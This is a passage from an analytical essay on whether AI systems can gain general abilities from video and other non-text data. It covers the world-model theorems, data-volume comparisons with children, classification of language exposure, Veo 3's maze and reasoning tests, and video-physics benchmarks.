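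There is also evidence that some of what a model learns from text is not specific to text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes training a network first on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The network then learned language up to 1.6 times as fast, according to Breslow and colleagues. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that similar artificial data helps with code and informal mathematics. The networks still needed text afterwards. The cellular automata paper's ultimate aim is to train almost entirely on artificial data, but even that plan includes a small collection of text to supply meaning.

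### What a general agent must know

In-context learning mostly concerns adaptation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address breadth more directly in *General agents contain world models*, where they prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. The proof assumes nothing about language or how the agent was trained.

It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, that the rules never change, and that there are at least two actions. P is the probability that an action taken in one state leads to a particular next state. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

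Under these conditions, someone who observes only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose an action works half the time (P = 0.5), and the agent is at least half as successful as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals with up to 101 sub-goals (n = 101). The estimate is then off by at most 0.1. Agents that handle longer goals or fail less often must have more accurate models.

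The method resembles working out what odds a gambler believes by offering a series of bets. The observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and a competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve. With enough of these choices, the observer can work out the probability. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can do so perfectly without revealing any world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment.

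The theorem doesn't show that a model which has learned to predict the world is general. The rules of chess are a perfect world model of chess, but knowing them doesn't make anyone a good player. An agent also has to plan, and Richens and colleagues note that one with a good world model could still fail because it plans badly. With unlimited computing, an agent could in principle use an accurate model to plan well for any goal, but only in the environment that the model describes. Their test environment had 20 states and five actions, so an agent that mastered it would still be extremely narrow.

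The theorem is encouraging for video because a general agent has to learn how its surroundings change, and it could plausibly learn how physical surroundings change from video. But the support is limited, because a mathematician also works with definitions and half-finished proofs, which cameras rarely record except as writing.

### Counting a child's bytes

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for 12 years before founding AMI, which builds world models, argues that sensory data has an advantage in volume. He said at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

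LeCun has made the comparison in numbers several times, and the numbers have changed. In a social media post in 2024, he assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying ten bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He compared this with a text corpus of 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and concluded that the child had seen about 50 times as much data. In later lectures he assumed one byte a second per fibre, which reduces the child's total to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He also updated the corpus to 3 × 10¹³ tokens at three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which makes the child's total only slightly larger than the corpus.

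Even a tie would mean that four years of one child's vision contain as many bytes as almost all the useful text on the internet. But bytes are a poor measure of information when the data is this redundant. By the later figures, a child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 million bytes, nearly all of which repeat earlier ones.

Counting glances instead of bytes reverses the comparison. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) estimates from the number of times a child's eyes settle on something that a five-year-old has seen between 10.6 and 84.8 million images. At 256 tokens per image, that is between 3 and 22 billion tokens. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion, at least 1,600 times as many. Such a coarse scheme surely loses detail that the eye picks up, but the comparison clearly depends more on the choice of unit than on anything known about children.

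LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a model can predict one part of the data from another only if the parts are related. Perfectly compressed data would look like random noise, so a model would have nothing to predict.

He is right that redundancy doesn't make data worthless. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports that networks learned to recognise high-level features of objects from the visual experience of a simulated newborn animal, even when its surroundings contained only a single object, seen from many positions. But his reply shows only that redundant data can teach a model something, and some redundant data, such as a film of a blank wall, would teach it very little. In the regression experiment, more examples of too few tasks made the network worse at new ones. It would be useful to know how many different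 problems a child's visual experience poses, but nobody has measured this.

The comparison with children is also weak because most four-year-olds have heard people talk for four years. The Nicaraguan homesigners had decades of visual experience and still failed tests of false belief. Children born blind grow up generally intelligent without any of those bytes. The byte count is a decent argument that sensory data won't run out, but it gives little evidence about whether such data is broad enough.

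### Acting as well as watching

Children also crawl, grab things and drop spoons to see what happens. Benjamin Spiegel, a computer science PhD candidate at Brown University, argues that this kind of interaction is essential. In his 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, he criticises the usual plan of training on text, images and actions, then joining the parts together.

Spiegel claims that many problems cannot be reduced to manipulating symbols. Researchers have shown that a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello keeps track of the board, and some take this as evidence that language models likewise build a model of the world. He replies that Othello is already made of symbols, so people can play a whole game with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. Some of what the network learned was also rules of thumb. One rule treated a square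 as empty if its name had not appeared before another's, which fails in some games. He suspects that language models similarly rely on a huge number of rules for combining words.

His other main argument, which is close to Levine's copying hypothesis, is that a model trained on concepts people have already developed may not learn to form new ones. Spiegel would rather have one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, moving and handling objects, and let any specialised skills emerge from using them.

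The first argument is persuasive about physical work, which Spiegel includes in his definition of general intelligence. It is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where language models have made great progress without bodies. It also applies to passive video as much as to text, because a model can predict many frames with rules of thumb too. The theorem by Richens and colleagues partly supports his emphasis on action, since an agent that succeeds at long and varied goals must have an accurate model of what its actions do.

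The argument about concepts is harder to dismiss, but it makes learning without text look harder too, since a robot would have to form its concepts from scratch. Spiegel himself writes that there is far less of the necessary data on embodied action than there is text and images. Simulation is the obvious way to produce more, and XLand, the generated 3D world in which DeepMind trained AdA, is one of the more ambitious tests of whether enough variety can make up for the lack of text.

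## How much language is already inside "non-linguistic" training?

Most of the systems people cite as evidence that AI can become generally capable without text learned from some text. Video generators are usually trained on a written description of every clip, and many robot models are built from models already trained on images and text. A model's text exposure is the amount of human language, in any form, that reached it in training. Language can enter training in several ways, and some could add far more to a model's abilities than others.

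### Captions, encoders and rewriters

Developers of video generators pair each training clip with a caption so that the model can generate videos from written descriptions. They rarely write the captions by hand. *VidaForge* (2026) describes an open data-preparation system in which a language model that can also process images writes captions of four lengths for each clip, based on frames from it. The longest is typically about 900 characters.

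A caption picks out what people would consider worth mentioning in a scene, which is much of what Lupyan and colleagues think language gives a learner. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how much captions help by training pairs of models on the same two billion web images and giving captions to only one model in each pair. They then attached each model to the same language model and asked questions about pictures. At five billion weights and above, the models trained without captions could match or beat the others on average. Captions therefore seem to matter less for seeing than many researchers had assumed. The result is much weaker evidence about reasoning, because a language model, Meta's Llama 3, answered the questions.

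A video generator that uses captions needs a text encoder, a network that turns words into numbers the video network can work with. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) lists it as one of three main parts of a typical text-to-video model. Early image and video generators often used the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Developers have since moved towards full language models, which *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) credits with "extensive world knowledge". If a user asks for New Zealand's national bird, such an encoder may already connect the phrase with a kiwi. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) measures the encoder's contribution to still images by swapping encoders, from 354 million to nine billion weights, while keeping everything else the same. A model that only continues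 footage from earlier frames needs no text encoder.

Some video services also pass the user's request through a language model, which rewrites it in more detail before the video model receives it. This rewriter can do all the reasoning needed to answer a question. *Thinking with Video* (2025) reports a test on Wan 2.5, a generator from Alibaba that lets users switch the rewriter off. Switching it off cut the rate of correct answers in the last frame from 78.4% to zero on school mathematics problems, and accuracy from 74.1% to zero on a broad test of general knowledge.

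OpenAI's Sora 2 spoke the right answer to 98.9% of the same kind of mathematics problem, but its written working was usually poor. In 115 cases where it got the answer right in both sound and picture, only 14% of the solutions on screen were fully correct. This would be expected if a rewriter had supplied the answers, but outsiders cannot test this by switching off whatever Sora 2 uses. Researchers can instead give the problem to a language model alone and see whether it succeeds, as Google's researchers did with some of the puzzles they gave Veo 3.

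### Borrowed weights, labels and goals

A model can also inherit language by starting from weights that another model learned from text. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) describes training an agent on pairs of screenshots. The agent learns to predict the second screenshot from the first and an action, and to infer the action from both screenshots. It started as a model that already handled text and images, so it did not learn from pixels alone. Vision-language-action models, which control robots, usually start from similar models.

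Weights inherited from an earlier model could carry over almost anything that model knew, so this is the hardest route to discount. A fairer test than training the same network on the new data from random weights would be to train it first on about as much data as the earlier model had, but without words. Without that first stage, the network may fail simply because it has had too little training of any kind.

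Language models also help choose the data. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained one of its filters on labels from a vision-language model, and *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) uses such a model to screen and caption clips in a single pass. Filtering alone gives the video model little information. A decision to keep or drop a clip carries at most one bit, so filtering the 716,000 clips in one *VidaForge* experiment conveyed at most about 90 kilobytes, the size of a 15,000-word text file.

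That experiment also tested the filtering by comparing the selected clips with a random selection of the same size. The researchers trained V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting hidden parts of video and uses no captions. It scored 15.7% at recognising actions after training on the selected clips and 15.3% after training on the random ones. With the same amount of training on a pool twice as large, containing both good and rejected clips, it scored 16.3%. The filters mostly selected for picture quality and against repetition, and selecting clips for what a model can learn from them might matter more.

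Labels can carry more information than filters. To train an agent on screen recordings, developers often need a second model, called a labeller, to infer which keys and mouse movements produced each recording. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* is built on a vision-language model. The labeller in *Watch and Learn* (2025) uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to spell out what the user typed. An agent trained on these labels is partly copying a language model's guesses. Developers can avoid this by training the labeller from scratch on recordings with logged keystrokes.

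People also write the goals and rewards for simulated worlds. A programmer who awards a point for reaching an exit has decided what the agent should pursue, and a well-chosen series of goals can teach it a great deal. But the agent receives only a number, so it makes sense to count a goal as text exposure only if the agent receives it in words. Researchers could measure how much the human choice of goals contributed by training other agents on goals that a program draws at random and comparing the results.

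### Speech and writing in the footage

Video without captions still contains any language the microphone and camera recorded. In the 3.14 million clips released with *VidaForge*, automatic tagging found someone apparently talking in 19.8% and visible writing in 40.9%.

Speech could teach a model most of what text can, including why people on screen are doing what they do. It is also the easiest source of language to remove, because developers can delete the soundtrack and compare models trained with and without it.

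Writing is much harder to remove, and a filtered corpus can still contain a lot of it. Developers filter it mainly to keep subtitles and logos from cluttering their data. *Goku* (2025) limits the largest block of text in a frame to 2% of the area at lower resolutions and 1% at higher ones. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, 1% is enough for a short line of text 400 pixels wide and 23 high. NVIDIA's filter is designed to remove text that an editor added but keep writing in the scene, such as street names. In the *VidaForge* experiment, visible text was the main reason for only 0.07% of rejections.

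Fan and colleagues showed that a model can benefit from this writing without captions. About half of their images contained some text, and 1.3% showed charts, tables or documents. When they trained a model only on that 1.3%, repeating the images to keep the amount of training the same, its score on questions about charts and documents rose from 26.8 to 40.4. A model of the same size trained on all the images with captions scored 36.1. They again attached Llama 3 for the test, so the vision model had to encode the letters but didn't have to understand the sentences.

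In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that a model can learn language from pixels. They turned web text in 16 languages into pictures, hid parts of each picture and trained a network to fill them in. After some further training on each task, their larger model scored 79.6 on a standard set of English comprehension tests. This was the same score as mBERT, an older Google model trained on ordinary text, and close to the 80.8 scored by Meta's XLM-R. The pixel model was trained on about 2.5 billion English words, while XLM-R's corpus had some 55 billion English tokens.

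These models are far weaker than today's language models, even though they were trained on pictures containing only text. Ordinary footage is much worse for learning language, because misspelling a shop sign adds very little to a video model's training error. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) estimates that a model needs 10 to 20 times as many tokens per weight to learn from raw pixels as from text, and most pixels in ordinary footage don't show writing. Street signs and subtitles therefore probably explain little of what video models can do, but a direct test would be better evidence than this inference. Researchers could find the writing in every frame with text-detection software, scramble the letters, and retrain the model on footage that looks almost the same but contains very little language.

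### Four grades of exposure

These routes fall into four grades.

| Grade | Language that reached the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No words in any form | An agent that earns points in a game with no writing |
| Incidental | Speech or writing that happens to be in the data, or a language model's help with filtering | A model trained on street footage without captions |
| Paired | Captions, transcripts or instructions supplied with the data | A video model trained from scratch on captioned clips |
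| Inherited | Weights from a language or vision-language model | A robot model that starts from a vision-language model |

A system takes the highest grade that applies to any of its parts. A generator that uses a language model as its text encoder therefore counts as inherited, even if its video network started from random weights. A rewriter has the same effect on the results as an inherited part, although it does not change what the video model learned. A fair test therefore has to switch the rewriter off or rule out its help. Action labels from a model built on a language model count as incidental, unless the labels are words.

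The grades rank exposure to language by kind, not by amount. A robot trained with a few hundred short commands has paired exposure, but its training data contains far less language than that of a model trained on millions of hours of uncaptioned lectures.

### Screen recordings

Recordings of people using computers are the hardest case to classify. A model can learn from them as video, without any text files, but the screens they show are full of text.

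In February 2026, Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* introduced FDM-1, the most ambitious attempt so far to train on such recordings without starting from a language model. The company paid contractors to record 40,000 hours of computer use along with their keystrokes and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a labeller, which then inferred the actions in 11 million hours of screen video. The company trained FDM-1 on part of that video to predict the next key press or mouse movement from the video and actions so far. OpenAI had earlier used the same method on 70,000 hours of video of Minecraft, a game with little text.

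FDM-1 can make a gear in Blender, a 3D modelling program, in a series of steps. In a mock banking app, it found a bug by trying as many different states as possible. After training on less than an hour of driving data, it could steer a real car around a block in San Francisco using the arrow keys. Before that extra training, it chose correctly among left, right and no key about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. These results are striking for a model with no inherited weights, and the driving suggests that some of its skill carries over to new settings. But they come from demonstrations and the company's own tests, and none involves much abstract work.

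In *Standard Intelligence*, Sequoia, an investor in the company, suggests that useful agents may begin "not with text, but with pixels". But according to a footnote in the company's own account, the training data include about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, partly to give the model a general grounding in language. Spread over 11 million hours, that is more than 30 tokens a second, far faster than anyone talks. The tokens may be single characters, or the transcripts may cover more than speech. Even at one character per token, they would amount to roughly 200 billion words, about as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. FDM-1 may have been trained on only some of this text, but it clearly belongs in the paired grade.

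Deleting the transcripts would still leave the text on the screen. The company has not published a word count, but if a typical recording shows 200 new words a minute, the whole collection contains about 130 billion words. Even a tenth of that would be five times the amount of English text that Kesen and colleagues used. FDM-1 is also well suited to learning from on-screen text, because its developers designed the video compression to keep text legible and tested whether the model could transcribe it.

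Keyboard input is another source of language. FDM-1 predicts key presses one at a time, so when the person in a recording types an email or a computer program, the model has to predict the next character, just as a character-level language model does.

Other screen agents have even more exposure to language. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) reports that training an existing model on 1.52 million labelled steps from 39,000 YouTube videos raised its success rate on a set of computer tasks from 9.3% to 15.8%. The company behind FDM-1 reported in *A Brief Fundraising Update* that it had raised $75 million and could now increase its computing by several orders of magnitude. It does not appear to have released a successor to FDM-1 by early December 2026.

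A corpus like this is "without text" only in its file format. A better test is whether a model has to read to predict the data well. Predicting street footage seldom requires reading, but predicting a screen recording often does, because what happens after a click depends on whether the button is marked "Save" or "Delete". By this standard, screen recordings belong with text, even if a developer removes every transcript and label. *Thinking with Video* proposes converting text collections into videos in which words appear one after another, as if on a whiteboard, so that video models can learn what the text contains. A developer could convert most of the web this way and still truthfully say the model was trained only on video.

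## Can models trained to generate video solve problems they were never taught?

If a user gives a video generator a picture of a maze and asks for a clip of a red circle moving to the exit, the clip may show a correct route, even though the developers trained the model only to generate video. Google researchers tested Veo 3 on dozens of such tasks in 2025. Their results are the best-known evidence that learning to generate video can produce abilities nobody trained for, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on how the generator works.

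### From noise to footage

Eight seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 1,280 by 720 pixels contain about 530 million colour values, far too many for a transformer to handle directly. Developers therefore train a compressor first, usually a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a latent code back into frames. An encoder that reduced the width and height by a factor of eight and merged every four frames would leave about 690,000 grid positions, each holding a short list of numbers. The generator works only on the latent code, which it splits into patches to use as tokens.

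In training, software takes the code x of a real clip and mixes it with random noise ε. In one common version the mixture is

z = (1 − t)x + tε

where t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives z and t and has to predict the difference ε − x. Training penalises the squared error

loss = ‖v(z, t, c) − (ε − x)‖²

where v is the network's prediction and c is anything else it receives, such as a written prompt. Suppose that one number in the code is 2 and the noise is −1. Halfway between them the mixture is 0.5, and the correct prediction is −3. Subtracting half of −3 from 0.5 gives back the original 2.

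To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over a few dozen steps. It can't do this in one step because many different videos could match the same heavy noise, and its first prediction is roughly an average of them. The early steps settle the layout and broad motion, and the later ones fill in detail.

The prompt and the first image steer this process. The network receives the encoded prompt at every step. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) supplied images by giving its generator a copy of the clip with only the opening frames filled in, plus a mask marking those frames. The network learned to produce a continuation that fitted the opening frames.

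### Answers in the form of a clip

In the main maze test in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, the first frame shows white paths, black walls, a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. The prompt asks for an animation in which the red circle slides along the white path and stops on the green circle, while the camera stays still. Any clip that fits both the picture and the prompt has to show a valid route, so making the clip means solving the maze. Software tracks the red circle from frame to frame and rejects the attempt if the circle goes through a wall or the goal moves.

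For other tasks the answer is a single picture, such as a photograph with every object outlined, and the researchers score either the last frame or the best one. Veo 3 often keeps animating a scene after completing the task, which can ruin the last frame. The researchers reduced this problem by asking Veo 3 to animate something harmless, such as a spinning colour wheel in the corner.

They generated 18,384 videos, most of them for seven tasks that they measured systematically. A wider survey of 62 tasks used 744 videos, with 12 attempts at each task. They sorted the tasks into four levels, each building on the one before. The table shows some of the better and worse results from the survey, as successes out of 12.

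| Level | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sharpening a blurred photo (12), finding edges (11) | Marking out separate objects (4) |
| Modelling | Reflections in a mirrored ball (12), a rock sinking in water (10) | How materials respond to a Bunsen burner (3) |
| Manipulation | Robot hands opening a jar (12), removing a background (10) | Adding colour to a black-and-white photo (1) |
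| Reasoning | Continuing a sequence of arrows (12), driving a robot to a target (7) | Guiding a mouse through a maze (2), sorting numbers (1) |

This is considerable breadth for computer vision, where each job usually has its own model. Veo 3 was still worse than specialised models at many of the tasks. At finding edges, for instance, its best of ten attempts scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the leading specialised system. All 62 tasks also start with a picture and end with a changed picture or a clip, so they are more alike than one might expect of so many tasks.

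The researchers judged the survey videos themselves and treated any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. Veo 3 therefore counts as able to sort numbers because numbered bubbles popped in the right order in one of 12 clips, but it would be fairer to say that it usually can't. "Never taught" also doesn't mean that the training data contained nothing similar. Google did not train Veo 3 specifically to solve mazes, but many people have posted videos of mazes, which may have been in the training data.

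### What 78% means

For the systematic tests, the researchers mostly report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Given ten attempts at each of 50 mazes on a five-by-five grid, Veo 3 solved 39 (78%). Its predecessor Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier, solved seven (14%), and most of its failures came from illegal moves early in the clip.

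If every attempt has the same chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a pass@10 of 78% requires a p of only about 14%. For Veo 2 the figure is 1.5%. Some mazes are presumably harder than others, which would make the true average for a single attempt higher than this. Even so, Veo 3 may well have failed most of its individual attempts at small mazes. Ten attempts are also useful only if something can pick out the right one. A program can easily do that for a maze, but not for most problems people care about.

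The same arithmetic matters even more for counting. In one test, researchers gave Veo 3 photographs of one to nine animals, asked it to line up all the animals from each photograph on a white background, and checked whether the number was right. It got the number right within ten attempts for up to 93% of photographs. But guessing a number from one to nine ten times would be right at least once 69% of the time, and Veo 2 did about that well. If the photographs were equally hard, Veo 3's result would imply a success rate of about 23% per attempt, twice the 11% expected from guessing. That is some ability to reproduce an exact number, but much less than 93% suggests.

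Veo 3 failed more clearly on visual analogies, in which it was shown one object changing and had to change another in the same way. It could copy changes of colour and size, but did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. It kept reflecting or rotating the object along the wrong axis, so taking a majority vote over several attempts made those two results even worse.

### Who solved the maze?

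Veo 3 learned to follow written prompts, so its training included at least text paired with video. Google's service also uses a prompt rewriter, and the researchers tested the model and rewriter together. The results therefore count as inherited unless there is good reason to think the rewriter did not supply the answers.

The researchers checked this for three tasks: mazes, robot navigation and completing a symmetrical pattern. They gave the starting pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that can also read images, and it could not reliably solve any of the three. This is decent evidence that the video network found the routes through the mazes, but weaker evidence that the rewriter contributed nothing, since a clearer description might have helped. The researchers did not run this check for most of the other tasks, and they concede that the language model probably solved the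 small Sudoku puzzles, which the system got right in eight of 12 attempts.

Gemini did much better when the researchers typed the maze out in characters, with a # for each piece of wall. It then beat Veo 3 on small mazes but fell behind on nine-by-nine ones. Video seems to suit this kind of problem, because each frame can show the whole maze. These results don't show how much Veo 3 learned from footage and how much it learned from captions.

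*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* concluded in 2025 that video models "are on a path" to becoming general-purpose vision models. The abstract listed for the 2026 ICML conference has the more cautious "may be on a path". The prediction in both versions is about vision rather than intelligence in general.

### Why long problems go wrong

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) judged Veo 3 much less favourably in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, calling video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 problems in 12 categories, from counting objects to finding features in medical scans. Each model made six videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as smoothness and following the instructions. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and the better of two Veo 3 versions averaged 1.45.

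Even those averages overstate the models' ability in one respect, because a model gets marks for a steady picture whether or not its answer is right. Kling v1, an early model from a Chinese company, had the highest score for steadiness, 2.43, but only 0.01 for following instructions. No model scored above 0.59 for following instructions. However, a model could also lose marks because the camera drifted, even if its answer was right.

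The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues averaged over six attempts, while Google's researchers mostly reported the best of ten. Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Veo 3's success rate at completing a random pattern symmetrically ranged from 4% to 68% across ten wordings that Google's researchers tried. One failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and even results from 59 carefully written prompts could understate it. But a person had to find the wording that worked, and a more general model would not need that help.

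The studies agree that Veo 3 does better on short problems than on long ones. Guo and colleagues found that it could trace a simple path with few branches, but took wrong turns and skipped steps on longer routes. The model also had trouble with abstract rules. In an example from the supplement to *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, it failed to move an arrow one unit forward and then one unit to its left.

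Google's researchers had suggested that a video generator can reason through successive frames, much as a language model reasons through successive written steps. They called this a chain of frames, and each frame of a maze video does show one more step of the route. But a standard generator removes noise from all the frames together, rather than finishing the first frame and using it to make the second.

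*Memento* (2026) cites analyses that found reasoning in these models happens over the denoising steps rather than across the frames, and that the generator fixes a plan of movement early on. A language model can do more sequential computation by writing more steps, but a video generator with a fixed number of denoising steps does no more for a long maze than for a short one. This would help explain why mazes get harder as the route gets longer, another finding *Memento* cites.

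One remedy is to make several short clips, starting each from the last frame of the one before. In *Memento*'s experiments, this helped with mazes, where a single frame shows everything the generator needs, but not with tasks where the frame left out part of the situation. For example, if someone hides a coin under one of three cups and shuffles them, the last frame shows only the cups. Words can record where the coin is, but a video generator has to put that information into the picture.

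Another remedy is to generate frames in order, so that each one depends on those before it. *ViDecide* (2026) reports that a generator trained this way solved 77.9% of FlowFree puzzles, in which the player joins matching dots with lines that must not cross. Two generators tuned on large collections of visual reasoning problems, but which still denoised all frames together, solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of a separate set of multi-step problems. *OpenCoF* (2026) also reports considerable gains after fine-tuning a generator on 11 families of reasoning videos. Some failures of current generators therefore come from their design, and better designs may remove them. But these gains came from training on puzzles, so they are not evidence that a generator would learn the same skills from ordinary footage.

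### Physical laws or similar cases

A generator might produce convincing footage of a falling apple because it has learned how things fall or because its training data included many similar clips. If it was given a text prompt, a third possibility is that the prompt specified that the apple falls, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out.

Kang and colleagues trained video generators from scratch, without text prompts, to continue simple simulated two-dimensional scenes from their opening frames. Only the compressor had earlier training, on images and video. The generators therefore had no exposure to text beyond any writing in the compressor's training images. This makes them far better evidence about language-free learning than Veo 3, although they were tiny by comparison.

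In the simplest scene, a ball rolls at constant speed. The generator was given three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. At speeds and sizes within the range of its training data, its average error in speed was 0.012, close to the 0.010 produced by the measuring method alone. Outside that range the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Neither increasing the training data from 30,000 videos to three million nor using a larger network reliably reduced it. A generator that had learned that a ball keeps its speed should have done about as well at any speed.

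Further tests led Kang and colleagues to think that the generators were instead copying the training clips that looked most similar. After training only on fast balls, some moving left and some right, a generator that saw a slow ball moving right sometimes made it turn round. In another experiment, all the balls in training were red and all the squares were blue. When the generator saw a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square. The same thing happened in all 1,400 tests of this kind, so colour evidently mattered more than shape in which clips the generator copied.

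The generators did much better at combining familiar objects in new ways. In a more complicated simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues held back ten combinations for testing. After training on six of the others, the generator produced physically implausible videos of the new combinations 67% of the time. The rate fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and to 10% with 60. The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the improvement may not have come from variety alone. But in the rolling-ball scene, a hundred times more videos of the same kind had not helped, which suggests that variety was the main cause.

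This resembles the regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues, in which a network generalised well within the kind of problem its training covered. The limitation may be mild for a video model trained on most of the world's footage, because few everyday events fall outside the range of its training. It matters more for science, where researchers often have to predict what nobody has yet seen. Kang and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but they are weaker evidence about much larger networks, since their largest model had 456 million weights.

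*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, which tests commercial-scale video generators against real footage. The researchers filmed 66 experiments, such as a ball hitting a row of dominoes, from three angles. A model gets the start of an experiment and has to produce the next five seconds, which software compares with the real film. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, because real events don't repeat exactly, and the difference between the two takes sets the highest score a model can expect. Their main finding was that how realistic a model's videos look has little to do with how well they match the physics.

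A low score on the original Physics-IQ test can reflect poor camera control as well as poor physics. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear prompts. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without giving its speed, so even a physicist could not have predicted the result. When they corrected the prompts, removed irrelevant movement from the real films and changed the scoring, the ranking of six newer generators shifted considerably. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because better prompts stopped its camera from moving, but it still came fifth.

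The original scores are also out of date. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) reports that recent generators are markedly better than those in the first Physics-IQ paper, which included the original Sora. But progress on familiar experiments is compatible with Kang and colleagues' explanation, because a larger training set contains more cases to copy. A better test would vary one quantity, such as gravity, far beyond its range in the training data and check whether the motion still followed the same equation.

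### The generators of late 2026

In their November 2026 paper, Hochlehnert and colleagues also gave Gemini Omni 1.1 and another recent generator, Seedance 2.5, a range of visual tasks, with and without finished examples. Both models were trained on, at a minimum, text paired with images or video.

Newer models can already attempt some tasks that Veo 3 failed. Veo 3 could not colour a scene according to the direction each surface faces, even with a colour guide in the picture. The newer models did this much better after seeing one finished example, although specialised systems are still ahead. This adaptation is useful but fairly shallow, because one example mostly shows which format to use, and the models may already have been able to infer the directions of the surfaces without it.

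Learning a new rule from examples is harder, and the results were mixed. On nine-by-nine mazes drawn as garden hedges, Omni 1.1 needed to see five solved mazes before it did significantly better than with none, while extra examples could make Seedance 2.5 worse. In a test of predicting where a rolling ball would land, errors were lowest with two or three examples and rose with more. The models sometimes blended the examples into the new scene, and fitting more examples into one picture also left less detail in each.

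The widest test used 50 tasks from *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 visual problems with automatic scoring. Across these tasks, five examples reduced errors only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance. AdA adapted much better, but only within its own simulated world.

There is much less evidence that video models can solve abstract problems. Veo 3 could not find the word "cheat" in a grid of letters, and when asked to solve a set of linear equations on a blackboard, it wrote nonsense. A prompt rewriter may well explain Sora 2's success at school mathematics. The task that came closest to abstract work in the November tests used five made-up rules for turning cells on a grid on or off. The prompt stated the exact rule, and the generator had to apply it for seven steps on a grid of nine by 16 cells. A short computer program would get all 1,008 cells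 across those steps right every time. Both generators made mistakes, and both did better after receiving examples, even though the prompt already gave the full rule.

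## Can an agent plan with a world model learned from video?

An agent that plans has to compare several possible futures, while a video generator produces only one plausible future. A robot deciding whether to push or lift a cup could run both actions through a world model, compare the predicted results and carry out the better action. LeCun thinks an agent that can't predict the consequences of its actions might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026). Ordinary video only partly prepares a model to make these predictions, because it shows what happened but rarely records the command that caused it. The model has to learn what it can from video alone, then learn what the agent's actions do from a much smaller set of recordings that include commands.

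### Predicting the picture or a summary of it

Generative world models predict the next frames or a compressed code for them. The main alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers that summarize it, and its predictor fills in the summary of any missing part without reconstructing the picture.

In its launch statement, LeCun's company AMI argues that generative methods work badly on real-world sensor data because so much of it is unpredictable (Conffab, *AMI Labs*, 2026). A JEPA can leave unpredictable details, such as moving leaves, out of its summary, and training favors this because including them would only add to its error.

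Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, use the loss

loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where y is a video clip, x is the same clip with some patches removed, and m tells the predictor where the missing patches were. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences, taken over the missing patches only.

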